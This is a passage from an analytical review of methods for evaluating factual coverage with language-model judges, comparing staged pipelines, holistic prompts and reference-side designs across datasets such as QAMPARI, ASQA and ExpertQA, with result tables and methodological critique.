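| Fellini | No match | "Il Maestro" accepted | Covered |
| Bergman | Bergman Jr. rejected | No match | Uncovered |
| Godard | Caputo rejected | No match | Uncovered |

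Stopping early saves model calls, and the whole process took 3.5 to 5 seconds per example. But because the pipeline stops once it has enough evidence to call a reference fact covered, it may not return every generated fact that conveys it.

Leaving out rejected pairs can cause a different problem. Suppose it takes two generated facts to match a reference fact, and the lexical filter finds only one of them. The model correctly rejects that fact because it isn't sufficient alone. The semantic filter may then find the other, but the pipeline has already excluded the first, so the model never evaluates the two together.

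### Results on three datasets

Ardestani and colleagues used 500 questions each from QAMPARI and RoMQA, whose answers are lists, and 200 from ExpertQA. RoMQA questions combine conditions, such as being a pianist and being born in Paris, and have 108 correct answers on average. Specialists in 32 fields wrote the ExpertQA questions. The researchers kept only the claims in ExpertQA's reference answers that were rated at least "a bit relevant" and "probably correct". GPT-4o wrote the answers to be evaluated for the two list datasets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them for ExpertQA.

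They scored the methods on two samples. The standard sample has 900 cases and keeps the natural mix of matches found by all methods, by several and by only one. The challenging sample has 300 cases, half found by several but not all methods and half found by only one. They tested the holistic prompt and two versions of the pipeline, one that checks entailment with Gemini 1.5 Flash and one that uses Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1 for the judge's matches.

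| Sample and dataset | Holistic (Gemini) | Pipeline (Gemini) | Pipeline (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, QAMPARI | 0.36 / 0.92 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Standard, RoMQA | 0.23 / 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.69 / 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.88 |
| Standard, ExpertQA | 0.43 / 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.52 / 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Challenging, QAMPARI | 0.23 / 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.70 / 0.76 |
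| Challenging, RoMQA | 0.30 / 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.50 / 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.78 / 0.74 |
| Challenging, ExpertQA | 0.50 / 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.64 |

On the standard samples of the list datasets, the holistic prompt found most of the true matches but also returned many false ones. It did worse than a plain search for the name, which had an F1 of 0.78 on QAMPARI and 0.66 on RoMQA. The pipeline mainly improved precision, as one would expect if self-mapping was the main problem.

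Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of matches a method accepts to true matches. For the holistic prompt, this ratio is about 2.6 on QAMPARI and 3.7 on RoMQA, so a coverage score based on its verdicts would greatly overstate how complete the answers were. For the Gemini pipeline, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.4. On ExpertQA, the ratio is 0.93 for the holistic prompt and 1.04 for the Gemini pipeline, so both totals would be nearly right even though about half of the matches each method accepted were false. The Qwen pipeline had the best F1 on ExpertQA, but its ratio was only 0.59, so its total would be much too low.

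### Matches that only one method found

Before they drew the samples, Ardestani and colleagues counted how often each method reported a match that no other method did.

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic prompt (Gemini) | 1,210 | 1,461 | 923 |
| Pipeline (Gemini) | 45 | 95 | 844 |
| Pipeline (Qwen) | 4 | 3 | 320 |
| Name or string search | 76 | 42 | 35 |
| All cases, with or without a match | 5,687 | 5,415 | 3,024 |

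They treat the holistic prompt's high counts of lone matches as a sign of false matches. But a lone match isn't necessarily false, since one method may find a paraphrase that the others miss. The comparison also favors the pipeline because its two versions use the same filters. A match that one version finds will often turn up in the other, and so not count as a lone match. The holistic prompt ran with only one model, so it had no second version that could produce the same matches.

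For the list datasets, the precision figures indicate that most of the matches accepted only by the holistic prompt were false. On QAMPARI, all methods agreed on 689 matches, several but not all agreed on 349 more, and the holistic prompt alone accepted another 1,210, so it accepted at most 2,248 in total. If 36% of those were true, as in the standard sample, there were about 809 true matches. If all 689 unanimous matches were true, then at most 120 of the 1,210 were, or about one in ten. The same calculation for RoMQA gives at most one in eight.

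The calculation is inconclusive on ExpertQA. All methods agreed on only 11 matches and some agreed on 597, so anywhere from about 5% to 70% of the holistic prompt's lone matches could be true. The Gemini pipeline had 844 lone matches there, almost as many as the holistic prompt's 923, so the counts are weak evidence that staged checking solved the problem of topical matches.

It is also unclear what counts as a case, because the study labels the totals as reference facts but describes the counts as pairs. If they are pairs, two methods that match the same reference fact to different sentences would each get a lone match, even if both sentences convey the fact. That would happen more often in paragraphs than in lists.

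### Errors at each stage

Ardestani and colleagues also examined 50 cases from each challenging sample by hand to find out which stage of the pipeline had failed. They found no extraction errors that affected later stages. A false match can only come from the entailment check, since the check is supposed to reject weak candidates. A missed match can come from the check, or from the filters if they never select the right candidate.

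| Error, as a share of 50 cases | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match, Gemini check | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| False match, Qwen check | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Match missed by the filters, either model | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Match missed by the Gemini check | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Match missed by the Qwen check | 4% | 6% | 12% |

The filters rarely lost a match. When they did, the cause was usually an alternative scientific name, an uncommon professional term, or a long generated fact paired with a very short reference fact.

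Gemini's false matches were mostly facts that were close but not specific enough. It accepted a general period where the reference gave a year, or a broad category where the reference named a member of it. Qwen was stricter and made the opposite mistakes, rejecting valid paraphrases and facts that contained extra but relevant context. Short prompts did not make Gemini strict enough, since 14 of 50 difficult cases ended in a false match even when it compared a few facts at a time. Changing the model helped a good deal.

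### Whether the stages caused the improvement

The scores depend on what counts as a true match. Ardestani and colleagues could not label thousands of cases by hand, so they tested whether a model could do it. Human annotators and three models labeled 80 pairs from QAMPARI and 80 from ExpertQA. The humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83 on QAMPARI and 0.85 on ExpertQA.

| Compared with the human majority | QAMPARI | ExpertQA |
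|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Majority of the three models | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The three models agreed with each other less, at 0.72 and 0.70. Llama, an open model from Meta, agreed with people about as well as the three-model majority did, so the main results use its labels.

These kappas are high but were computed from few pairs. If the labels were split evenly between match and non-match, a kappa of 0.87 on 80 pairs would mean about five disagreements, and a few more would lower it noticeably. The human annotators were also the study's authors. The labels would be more convincing if they came from annotators who had no stake in the pipeline and didn't know which method had proposed each match. The study gives no agreement figures for RoMQA.

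The disagreements between the human and model majorities fell into six types, each with an example:

| Source of disagreement | The case | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The answer locates the town of Pittston but omits Luzerne County | Match | No match |
| Broad summary | The answer describes Finneas O'Connell's work with Billie Eilish but not the producer credit for "Bad Guy" | Match | No match |
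| Related entity | The answer describes Apuí, a municipality, and the reference the Apuí Mosaic, a conservation area | No match | Match, for some |
| Different scope | The reference is about investment and jobs, the answer about market access and uncertainty | Match | No match |
| Partial coverage | The answer includes one of two required points about professional ethics | Match | No match |
| Expert inference | The reference says certain illegally employed workers may get no compensation for dismissal, the answer that the labor law applies only to legal employment | No match | Match |

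In most disagreements, people accepted a match that the models rejected. The economics example under "different scope" looks much like a topical match, and the human majority accepted it. Some of the holistic prompt's false matches on ExpertQA may therefore be false only by Llama's stricter standard. Human labels would probably raise the precision of the more lenient methods, including the holistic prompt and the Gemini pipeline.

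The format of the labeling task may also favor the pipeline. Llama judged one reference fact against one generated fact, which is nearly the same task as the pipeline's "Match" or "No Match" check. If models share a tendency when judging isolated pairs, such as ignoring what the rest of the answer makes clear, that alone would make the pipeline's results agree with the labels. Pairwise labels also miss any match that requires combining two generated facts.

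None of this justifies the holistic prompt's results on the list datasets, because matching a reference fact to itself is wrong by any standard. But a program could prevent self-mapping without staged checking, by requiring the judge to cite generated facts by identifier and discarding any match that doesn't. Ardestani and colleagues don't report how many false matches were self-mappings, so we can't tell how much of the gap this would close, though it might be most of it.

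They also tested the holistic prompt with only one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old. Using Qwen raised the pipeline's F1 on every sample, and it might have done the same for the holistic prompt. They chose the thresholds through manual trials on 50 examples from each dataset, so the pipeline might do less well on new data. The results show that this pipeline beat this prompt, but not that several calls are generally better than one.

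*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, by Dejl, Barry and colleagues, found the reverse. It compared three ways to find what a response leaves out of a set of source texts. The first was a single call containing the question, the sources and the response. The second extracted statements and tested them for entailment pair by pair. The third turned the texts into questions, answered them from each text and compared the answers. In a manual check of each method's output on 50 examples, the single call was fully correct on 88%, the question-based pipeline on 66% and the entailment pipeline on 48%.

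Dejl and colleagues think the entailment pipeline did badly because it judged each statement without its context. The pipeline also had no filter to narrow the candidates. It tests statements from the response against those from the sources in both directions, and the source statements against each other, so 20 response statements and 30 source statements would require 2,070 judgments.

The single call also sometimes failed to match equivalent statements that were worded differently when the source texts were long. Its accuracy depended more on the choice of model than the question-based pipeline's did. Across five models, the standard deviation of its average score was 0.044, compared with 0.009 for the pipeline.

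The two studies set different tasks. In the comparison by Dejl and colleagues, each method had to extract the facts from the sources itself, so a pipeline could fail when extracting facts or filtering them for relevance. Ardestani and colleagues gave both the holistic prompt and the pipeline ready-made lists of facts. Their pipeline only had to match the lists, and its filters lost few matches. Extra stages improve accuracy when they prevent more errors than they introduce, and the balance depends on the task and the model.

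### Facts that lose their conditions

Any method that compares extracted facts depends on what the extraction preserved. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied SAFE, an earlier system that breaks answers into facts and checks them with web searches. From an answer about gold, SAFE extracted the statement that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more" but left out the answer's condition that demand for gold jewelry disappeared. This made the forecast much more alarming than the original.

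Four annotators reviewed 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 prompts and judged 12.68% of them incomplete. Of the incomplete facts, 51% lacked a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% made a comparison without naming the other side. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 facts from an answer and missed 1.24 others, usually statements of cause or time that connected two sentences.

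Dropping a condition during extraction can cause a false match, because the extracted fact may entail a reference fact that the answer itself does not. Dropping a causal link can cause a miss. If the reference fact is that one event caused another, and extraction kept both events but not the connection, none of the extracted facts will entail it, however good the judge is. Ardestani and colleagues found no such errors in their sample, but their rules kept list entries and sentences whole, and these are less likely to lose a condition than very small facts are.

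VeriFact, Liu and colleagues' pipeline, addresses this with an extra round of editing. Three models look for incomplete and missing facts, and when at least one of them flags a problem, a model adds the missing context or writes the missing fact. Single models agreed poorly with the annotators, with an average kappa of 0.33, but together the three found 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. Liu and colleagues accept the false alarms because an unnecessary edit usually leaves a complete fact intact.

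They then tested extraction on answers chosen because SAFE had trouble with them, for which annotators reviewed 1,168 facts and wrote corrected versions.

| Measure | SAFE | VeriFact |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete facts | 56.7% | 22.5% |
| Missing facts per answer | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Human-written facts covered | 77.5% | 87.1% |

The 56.7% is much higher than the earlier 12.68% because of how the answers were chosen, so it is a poor estimate for typical answers. GPT-4o counted the incomplete facts with the same prompt it had used to flag them for repair, which could make VeriFact look better than it is. A version without GPT-4o still reduced the share to 26.3%, so most of the improvement must be due to something else. More than a fifth of the facts remained incomplete after editing.

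Incomplete facts also affect fact-checking results. When annotators completed the facts by hand, the fact-checking system gave 24.9% of the edited facts a different label. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so checking incomplete facts can make a model look more accurate than it is.

The same study introduced FactRBench, a set of 1,096 questions with reference facts for measuring recall. For 649 questions from conversations with chatbots, the reference facts are statements that passed VeriFact's check, taken from four models' answers. For 447 questions from Reddit forums, they come from popular human answers. Llama 3.3 70B checks whether the whole response supports each reference fact, so this step doesn't require extracting facts from the response.

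Recall depended heavily on the source of the reference facts. GPT-4o's recall was 77.1% on the chatbot questions and 16.5% on the Reddit questions. The higher figure is inflated because GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied reference facts. Mistral-123B was not one of them, but its recall still fell from 67.3% to 16.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because human answers are more diverse. Models may also tend to include the same facts as each other, which would raise their recall against a reference list written by models. Jafari and colleagues avoid this by taking their reference facts from retrieved documents instead of model answers.

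### True facts in a false order

An account can be false even when its facts are complete and accurate. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Mike and Amy. Mike hit Amy, they broke up, and later Amy went to the movies with John. A retelling that begins with the trip to the movies suggests that the trip provoked Mike to hit Amy. A method that checks the three facts separately would accept them all, because each is true. Coverage recall would also miss the problem.

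Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini divided each summary into events, a program rearranged them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the new sequence as a coherent story. Each summary has four false versions. The researchers measure each version's difficulty by the share of event pairs whose order is reversed, which is 80% to 90% at the easiest level and 5% to 15% at the hardest.

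An evaluation method scores each text on how well it agrees with the source. Zheng and colleagues report AUC-ROC, the probability that a correct summary scores higher than a false one. Random guessing gives an AUC-ROC of 50%.

| Method | Average | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, fact by fact (GPT-4o-mini) | 50.45% | 49.65% |
| Holistic judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 64.23% | 58.57% |
| DoveScore (GPT-4o-mini) | 65.25% | 57.87% |

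FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected, since it ignores order. The holistic judge was given the whole text and could have detected the change, but it did so unreliably. GPT-4o-mini was on average the best holistic judge tested, but all the models were fairly small, so a stronger judge might do much better.

DoveScore is their proposed remedy. It separates events from descriptions, checks both against the source, and then compares the order of the events that passed. Its formula is

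DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

where α is the share of facts that are events, S_E the share of events that are correct, S_D the share of descriptions that are correct, and S_EO the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose the false story about Amy also describes her, correctly, as beautiful. It then has three events and one description, so α is 3/4, and all four facts are correct. Of the three pairs of events, only the violence and the breakup are in the right order, so S_EO is 1/3. The score is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1, or 0.50, where a fact-by-fact check would give 1.

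With the same model, DoveScore was almost 15 points better than FActScore but only one point better than the holistic judge, and it was slightly worse at the hardest level. The formula helps explain this. When only 5% to 15% of the pairs are reversed, S_EO stays at 0.85 or higher even if the comparison is perfect, and a few mistakes in sorting or checking the events can hide such a small drop.

The order score also doesn't account for whether a reversal matters, so swapping two unrelated scenes lowers it as much as swapping a cause and its effect. An evaluator who cares about a particular sequence, such as whether a symptom came before or after a drug, could write a separate check for it, as Chen and colleagues do.

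## Whether to break down the answer, the reference or neither

A judge can look for each of the answer's facts in the reference, which exposes unsupported statements, or look for each of the reference's facts in the answer, which exposes omissions. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares four designs: these two, a prompt that checks in both directions, and a holistic prompt. Each design used a single call, so the number of calls can't explain differences between their results.

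The task is simpler than fact matching. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, then labels the whole answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang counts a correct answer as partially supported if it leaves out part of the reference.

### How an incomplete answer passes every check

One test question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference contains two facts: construction started on 28 July 1923, and work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The answer gives only the 1923 date.

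| Starting point | Fact to look for | In the other text? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Construction started on 28 July 1923 | Yes |
| Reference | Construction started on 28 July 1923 | Yes |
| Reference | Work on the arch began on 26 October 1928 | No |

A judge that starts from the answer has only one fact to check, and the check ends once it finds support for that fact. Factual precision is 1/1, although coverage recall is only 1/2. Claude Opus 4.6 returned "supported" when told to break down the answer, but "partially supported" when told to break down the reference or given the holistic prompt.

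The judge could have noticed the missing date in the first case too, because the whole reference was in its prompt, but its instructions didn't tell it to look for omissions. Models seem to be poor at noticing omissions unprompted. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and had models review them. The models caught wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions. To catch an omission, a reviewer has to work out independently what is missing, whereas a wrong addition is on the page to be questioned. Zhang's judges had an easier job, since the reference contained the missing fact.

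### The four prompts

| Design | Instruction to the judge | What it returns besides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-side | Break the answer into facts and look for each in the reference | All answer facts, the supported ones and the unsupported ones |
| Holistic | Weigh correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style, without breaking down the answer | A summary of the evidence and a list of unsupported or missing points |
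| Reference-side | Break the reference into facts and look for each in the answer | All reference facts, the covered ones and the missing ones |
| Two-sided | Do both | All six lists |

None of the prompts defines the three labels. The holistic prompt mentions completeness and the reference-side prompt asks for missing facts, but the main answer-side prompt mentions neither. A judge that calls the Sydney answer "supported" may therefore be following its instructions. A fairer test would have put the same definition of "partially supported" in all four prompts.

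All four also call for the label before the lists, so a judge that follows this order gives its label before it writes down any facts. It could still go through the facts first, in hidden reasoning or in text before the JSON, but for the three main judges, 77% of the answer-side replies and 69% of the reference-side replies contained only the JSON object. The designs may differ mostly in what they direct the judge's attention to, and less in how carefully it checks each fact. Zhang makes no claim about what the models do internally.

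Writing the lists first would not necessarily fix the labels. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested this order on claims with mixed evidence, for which judges too often chose a one-sided verdict. The judge listed the evidence for and against the claim in one call, then gave its verdict in a second call that included the list. This corrected 42% to 55% of the one-sided errors, depending on the model. With the strongest judge, most of the apparent gain was indiscriminate, and the lists did little to help it tell mixed evidence from one-sided evidence. In the reference-side design, a program could avoid the problem by working out the label from the lists, marking support as partial when some facts are covered and some are missing. Zhang scored only the label that the judge wrote.

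### Questions, labels and judges

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired every question with two answers, which makes 400 rows per dataset. One answer is always a word-for-word copy of the reference, labeled "supported".

| Dataset | The other answer | Its label |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | A wrong answer from the dataset, typically a misconception | Unsupported |
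| ASQA, ambiguous questions with several sub-questions | The first half of the sub-questions, each with a short answer | Partially supported |
| QAMPARI, questions answered by a list | The first half of the list | Partially supported |

Every design accepted 94% to 100% of the copies, so the designs differ mainly on the other 200 rows. A judge that always returned "supported" would score 50%.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and the small Google model Gemini Flash Lite ran all four designs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran only the answer-side and holistic designs.

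### Accuracy

The table shows the percentage of rows that each judge labeled correctly.

| Dataset and judge | Answer-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85.00 | 97.50 | 90.00 |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 72.00 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00 | 69.75 | 86.75 | 75.50 |
| ASQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50 | 81.00 | – | – |
| QAMPARI, Opus 4.6 | 97.50 | 99.25 | 99.50 | 98.25 |
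| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 92.75 | 99.75 | 99.50 | 98.75 |
| QAMPARI, Gemini Flash Lite | 95.25 | 99.25 | 99.75 | 99.25 |
| QAMPARI, Sonnet 4.6 | 96.25 | 99.50 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | 97.50 | 97.00 | 98.50 | 98.00 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.75 | 96.75 | 97.25 | 98.00 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.25 | 93.00 | 95.50 | 96.75 |
| TruthfulQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.50 | 94.50 | – | – |

On ASQA, the answer-side design scored 7.25 to 15.5 points lower than the holistic prompt, and the reference-side design scored 12.5 to 21.25 points higher. The differences were larger on the incomplete answers alone. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of them with the answer-side prompt, 46.5% with the holistic prompt and 87% with the reference-side prompt. Its overall score with the answer-side prompt was 56.5%, little better than it would have scored by calling every answer supported.

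These gaps are too consistent to be due to chance. For each question, Zhang compared how many of the two rows each design got right. With Opus 4.6, the reference-side design beat the holistic prompt on 50 questions and lost on none. With GPT-4.1 it won on 84 and lost on one, and with Gemini it won on 69 and lost on two.

On QAMPARI, the holistic prompt scored above 99%, so the reference-side design had almost no room to improve on it. The answer-side design made the same kind of error as in the Sydney example. One question asked what the Iranian carmaker Saipa manufactured. The reference lists five models and the answer only two of them, yet Opus 4.6 returned "supported". With GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the answer-side design fell further behind on questions with eight or more reference answers, by up to 12.3 points. On ASQA, the gap did not grow with the number of sub-questions.

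On TruthfulQA the order was reversed, with the answer-side design scoring 0.5 to 3.25 points above the holistic prompt. The difference is convincing for Gemini and Sonnet 4.6, where the answer-side design did better on 12 questions and worse on none, but for Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 it rests on only four questions each. One question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference is that it depends on the country, and the answer is "the right side". Opus 4.6 labeled the answer partially supported with the holistic prompt and unsupported with the answer-side prompt.

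Zhang hypothesizes that checking one claim at a time helps a judge detect contradictions. If so, the claims could come from the reference instead of the answer. The reference-side design also labeled the driving answer unsupported, and it beat the holistic prompt on TruthfulQA with all three judges, though not significantly with GPT-4.1.

Checking in both directions did not combine the strengths of the one-sided designs. On ASQA, the two-sided design scored 7.5 to 13 points below the reference-side one. This may be because the two checks conflict when an answer is incomplete. For example, all of the answer's facts may be supported while half of the reference facts are missing from it, and the prompt has no rule for turning those findings into one label.

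Separate calls would avoid that conflict. *Thomson* (2026), on models for professional work such as legal research, describes DeCE, a judging method that scores precision and recall in two independent prompts. A mistake in one score, such as an overly strict list of required points, then can't affect the other. Zhang did not test this arrangement.

### Token costs

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. These are the average totals per call for Opus 4.6, counting both the prompt and the reply:

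| Dataset | Answer-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 570 | 493 | 631 | 852 |
| QAMPARI | 803 | 511 | 862 | 1,258 |
| TruthfulQA | 336 | 365 | 327 | 431 |

Across the three main judges, the reference-side design used 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic prompt on ASQA and 63% to 69% more on QAMPARI, where the judge must write out long lists. It was much more accurate than the holistic prompt on ASQA but practically no more accurate on QAMPARI.

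Token totals can understate the difference in price, because providers often charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. On QAMPARI with Opus 4.6, the answer-side design used 57% more tokens in total than the holistic prompt, but its median reply was more than twice as long (339 tokens against 156.5). Zhang did not measure prices or running times.

The reference-side judge also re-extracts the same reference facts for every answer it grades. An evaluator who compares many systems could prepare the list once. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts write and verify the reference facts in advance. Three models then check each fact separately against the answer, and the majority decides. This takes many more model calls, but no judge can skip a reference fact while splitting up the text.

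### Whether the prompt's wording or format explains the gap

Zhang also examined why the answer-side design did worse than the holistic prompt on ASQA. These checks used 50 ASQA rows, so each row counts for two points, and did not include the reference-side design.

The first possible explanation is the wording, since the main answer-side prompt does not mention completeness. Zhang wrote two more versions of each prompt, and one of the new answer-side versions asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". Opus 4.6 scored 78% with all three answer-side versions and 88% to 94% with the holistic ones. Zhang tested Sonnet 4.6 only with the new versions, and it scored 72% to 76% with the answer-side prompts and 88% with the holistic ones. Mentioning completeness evidently wasn't enough to close the gap, perhaps because the steps in that prompt still had the judge check only the answer's own assertions.

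Another check kept the holistic instructions but requested the answer-side output fields, with names such as "atomic_claims" and "supported_claims".

| Judge | Answer-side prompt | Holistic instructions, answer-side fields | Holistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 62% | 72% |

Zhang concludes that matching the output fields does not close the gap, but the middle column is much closer to the left one. Changing the fields and little else removed most of the holistic prompt's advantage, even though the instructions still named completeness and told the judge not to break down the answer. The field names may matter more than the instruction to break the answer down, although the evidence is four rows with one judge and five with the other.

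The length of the reply made little difference. With limits of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 76% each time with the answer-side prompt and 86% to 88% with the holistic one. GPT-4.1 scored 58% to 60% with the answer-side prompt and 66% to 70% with the holistic one.

### Changes to the reference and the answer

Cutting the reference off after its first sentence lowered accuracy on ASQA by 20 to 24 points for both designs. The drop may reflect the labels rather than worse judging, because Zhang kept the labels made for the full reference. An answer that covers half of the full reference may cover all of the shortened one, so a judge could correctly answer "supported" and still be marked wrong. The same cut had no effect on TruthfulQA. With no reference at all, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% on TruthfulQA and between 26% and 48% on ASQA.

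Zhang then replaced each reference with one from another example. This changed 34% to 50% of the verdicts on ASQA and at most 5% on TruthfulQA. Both figures are surprisingly low, because a reference from a different question should leave nearly every ASQA answer unsupported, along with the half of the TruthfulQA answers that copy the old reference. The judges may have relied on what they already knew. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee et al., 2026) found that scores become unreliable when a reference conflicts with the judge's own knowledge. The way the references were swapped could also explain the low figures. Each question has two rows with the same reference, so if every row received the next row's reference, half of the rows would keep the same reference. That would produce roughly the reported pattern on both datasets.

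Two other changes, adding a "distractor" to the reference and adding padding to the answer, altered at most 10% of the verdicts. Both were mild tests, because the distractor was only a warning that unrelated details might appear, with no such details included, and the padding was labelled as filler that should not change the factual content. In a separate test, judges compared two answers side by side, and reversing their order changed the preferred answer in at most 4% of cases.

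### Complete or merely correct

The reference-side design's high scores depend on how Zhang made the labels. An incomplete ASQA answer lacks half of the expected sub-answers, and looking for missing reference facts tests for almost exactly that. The complete answers are exact copies, so the judge never has to recognize a paraphrase like "Il Maestro" for Fellini.

The three datasets also do not test the main weakness of the reference-side design, which is that its prompt does not tell the judge to check for statements that go beyond the reference. The judge could therefore miss an invented fact in an answer that also contains every reference fact. None of the constructed rows contains such an answer.

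Zhang labeled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset, judging whether the answer was factually correct given the question and the reference. These labels agreed with the constructed ones on 51 rows. The other nine were all ASQA answers that the construction rule labeled partially supported and Zhang labeled supported. For a question about when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, the answer gives 6 December 1865, and the reference also includes the date the amendment passed. Someone who wanted only the ratification date would consider the answer complete. Other cases are less clear. For a question about a Japanese hotel that one family has run for 1,300 years, the answer names Hōshi Ryokan and omits a second hotel in the reference, Nishiyama Onsen Keiunkan.

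The ranking reverses in these nine rows. Each cell gives the number of correct verdicts out of 60, first against the constructed labels and then against Zhang's labels.

| Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-side | 53 / 54 | 49 / 54 | 48 / 55 |
| Holistic | 55 / 52 | 50 / 53 | 50 / 53 |
| Reference-side | 59 / 50 | 56 / 51 | 55 / 52 |

With Opus 4.6, the reference-side design drops from 59 under strict completeness to 50 under factual correctness, which means that it called all nine answers partially supported, a verdict that is correct only under strict completeness. The sample is too small to estimate how people in general would rank the designs. The answer-side design leads the holistic prompt by only one or two rows under Zhang's labels, and Zhang was the only annotator and may have seen the judges' verdicts before labeling. But the reversal comes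 only from the change of standard, because each judge's verdicts are the same under both.

### Answers written by models

Zhang also had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answer 50 ASQA questions and labeled the 100 full answers "supported". Zhang then cut each answer to roughly its first third and labeled the shortened version "partially supported". The cells show the percentage of full answers and of shortened answers that each judge labeled as expected.

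| Judge | Answer-side | Holistic | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 34 / 54 | 30 / 65 | 19 / 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 28 | 64 / 49 | 23 / 75 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 66 / 37 | 74 / 49 | 36 / 76 |

The reference-side design rejected most of the full answers as incomplete. It may often have been right, since nobody verified that the full answers covered the references. The labels on the shortened answers are unreliable too. In 25 of the 100 cases, the rule meant to shorten the answer only added a period. A judge that gives identical content the same label will disagree with one of the two labels in each of those pairs, so it can agree with at most 87.5% of the 200 labels.

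Even if the strict verdicts were correct, the label wouldn't be much use here. The reference-side design labeled about three quarters of the shortened answers "partially supported", and it did not label 64% to 81% of the full answers "supported". An evaluator could hardly tell from the labels which answers had lost two thirds of their text. Coverage recall can distinguish them, and the reference-side reply already includes the lists needed to calculate it, but Zhang did not check whether those lists were accurate.

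### Why this does not contradict the LongRecall result

Ardestani and colleagues found that a holistic prompt, which had an F1 of 0.52 on the standard sample, did much worse than a staged pipeline. Zhang found that a holistic prompt, which was more than 99% accurate, did better than one that breaks down the answer. Both studies used QAMPARI.

The two numbers come from different tasks. Ardestani and colleagues asked the judge to identify which generated facts in GPT-4o's answers conveyed each reference fact. Zhang asked for one label per answer, and each answer was either the full reference list or its first half, copied word for word. A judge can get that label right by comparing the lengths of the two lists. Zhang's result also contains no matches, so it can't show self-mapping, which probably accounts for many of the false matches in the first study.

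The LongRecall pipeline also makes several calls with short prompts, whereas each of Zhang's designs makes a single call. Zhang's results are therefore no evidence for or against staging. The effect of staging varies between datasets. Dejl and colleagues found that a single call beat their question-based pipeline with four of five models on one dataset of conflicting texts, but that the pipeline won with three of the five on another.

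The two studies also use different standards for their labels. In LongRecall, a language model labeled single pairs of facts, while Zhang's main labels come from a rule about how much of the reference an answer contains. In both studies, labels assigned by hand were often more lenient.

The studies agree on the direction of checking. The LongRecall pipeline splits up the answer, but then takes the reference facts one at a time and searches for each, as Zhang's reference-side judge does. Neither study tried that procedure in a single call on the LongRecall lists. Such a test would show how much of the pipeline's advantage came from starting with the reference and how much from the separate calls.

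## How prompt choices change accuracy and consistency

Anyone writing a matching prompt has to decide how many facts to put in each call, in what order, which verdicts to allow and whether to ask for explanations. Researchers have tested these choices one at a time, but mostly on rubric criteria, which are requirements that an answer meets or fails. Some criteria are reference facts in another form, such as "states that Fellini directed *8½*". Others cover form or conduct, such as whether a table has the required columns or whether a programming assistant read a file before editing it. The results that apply best to fact matching come from criteria about whether a text contains specific content.

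### How well judges check one criterion

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 cases. Each case has one criterion, one model-written output and a human label for whether the output meets the criterion. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, with an average length of about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843 it is a coding transcript, a record of everything a programming assistant wrote and did, with an average length of about 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labeled every case. They agreed on 90.4% (a kappa of 0.81), and the researchers rechecked the rest.

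The scores are balanced accuracies, averaged over four categories of criteria and multiplied by 100.

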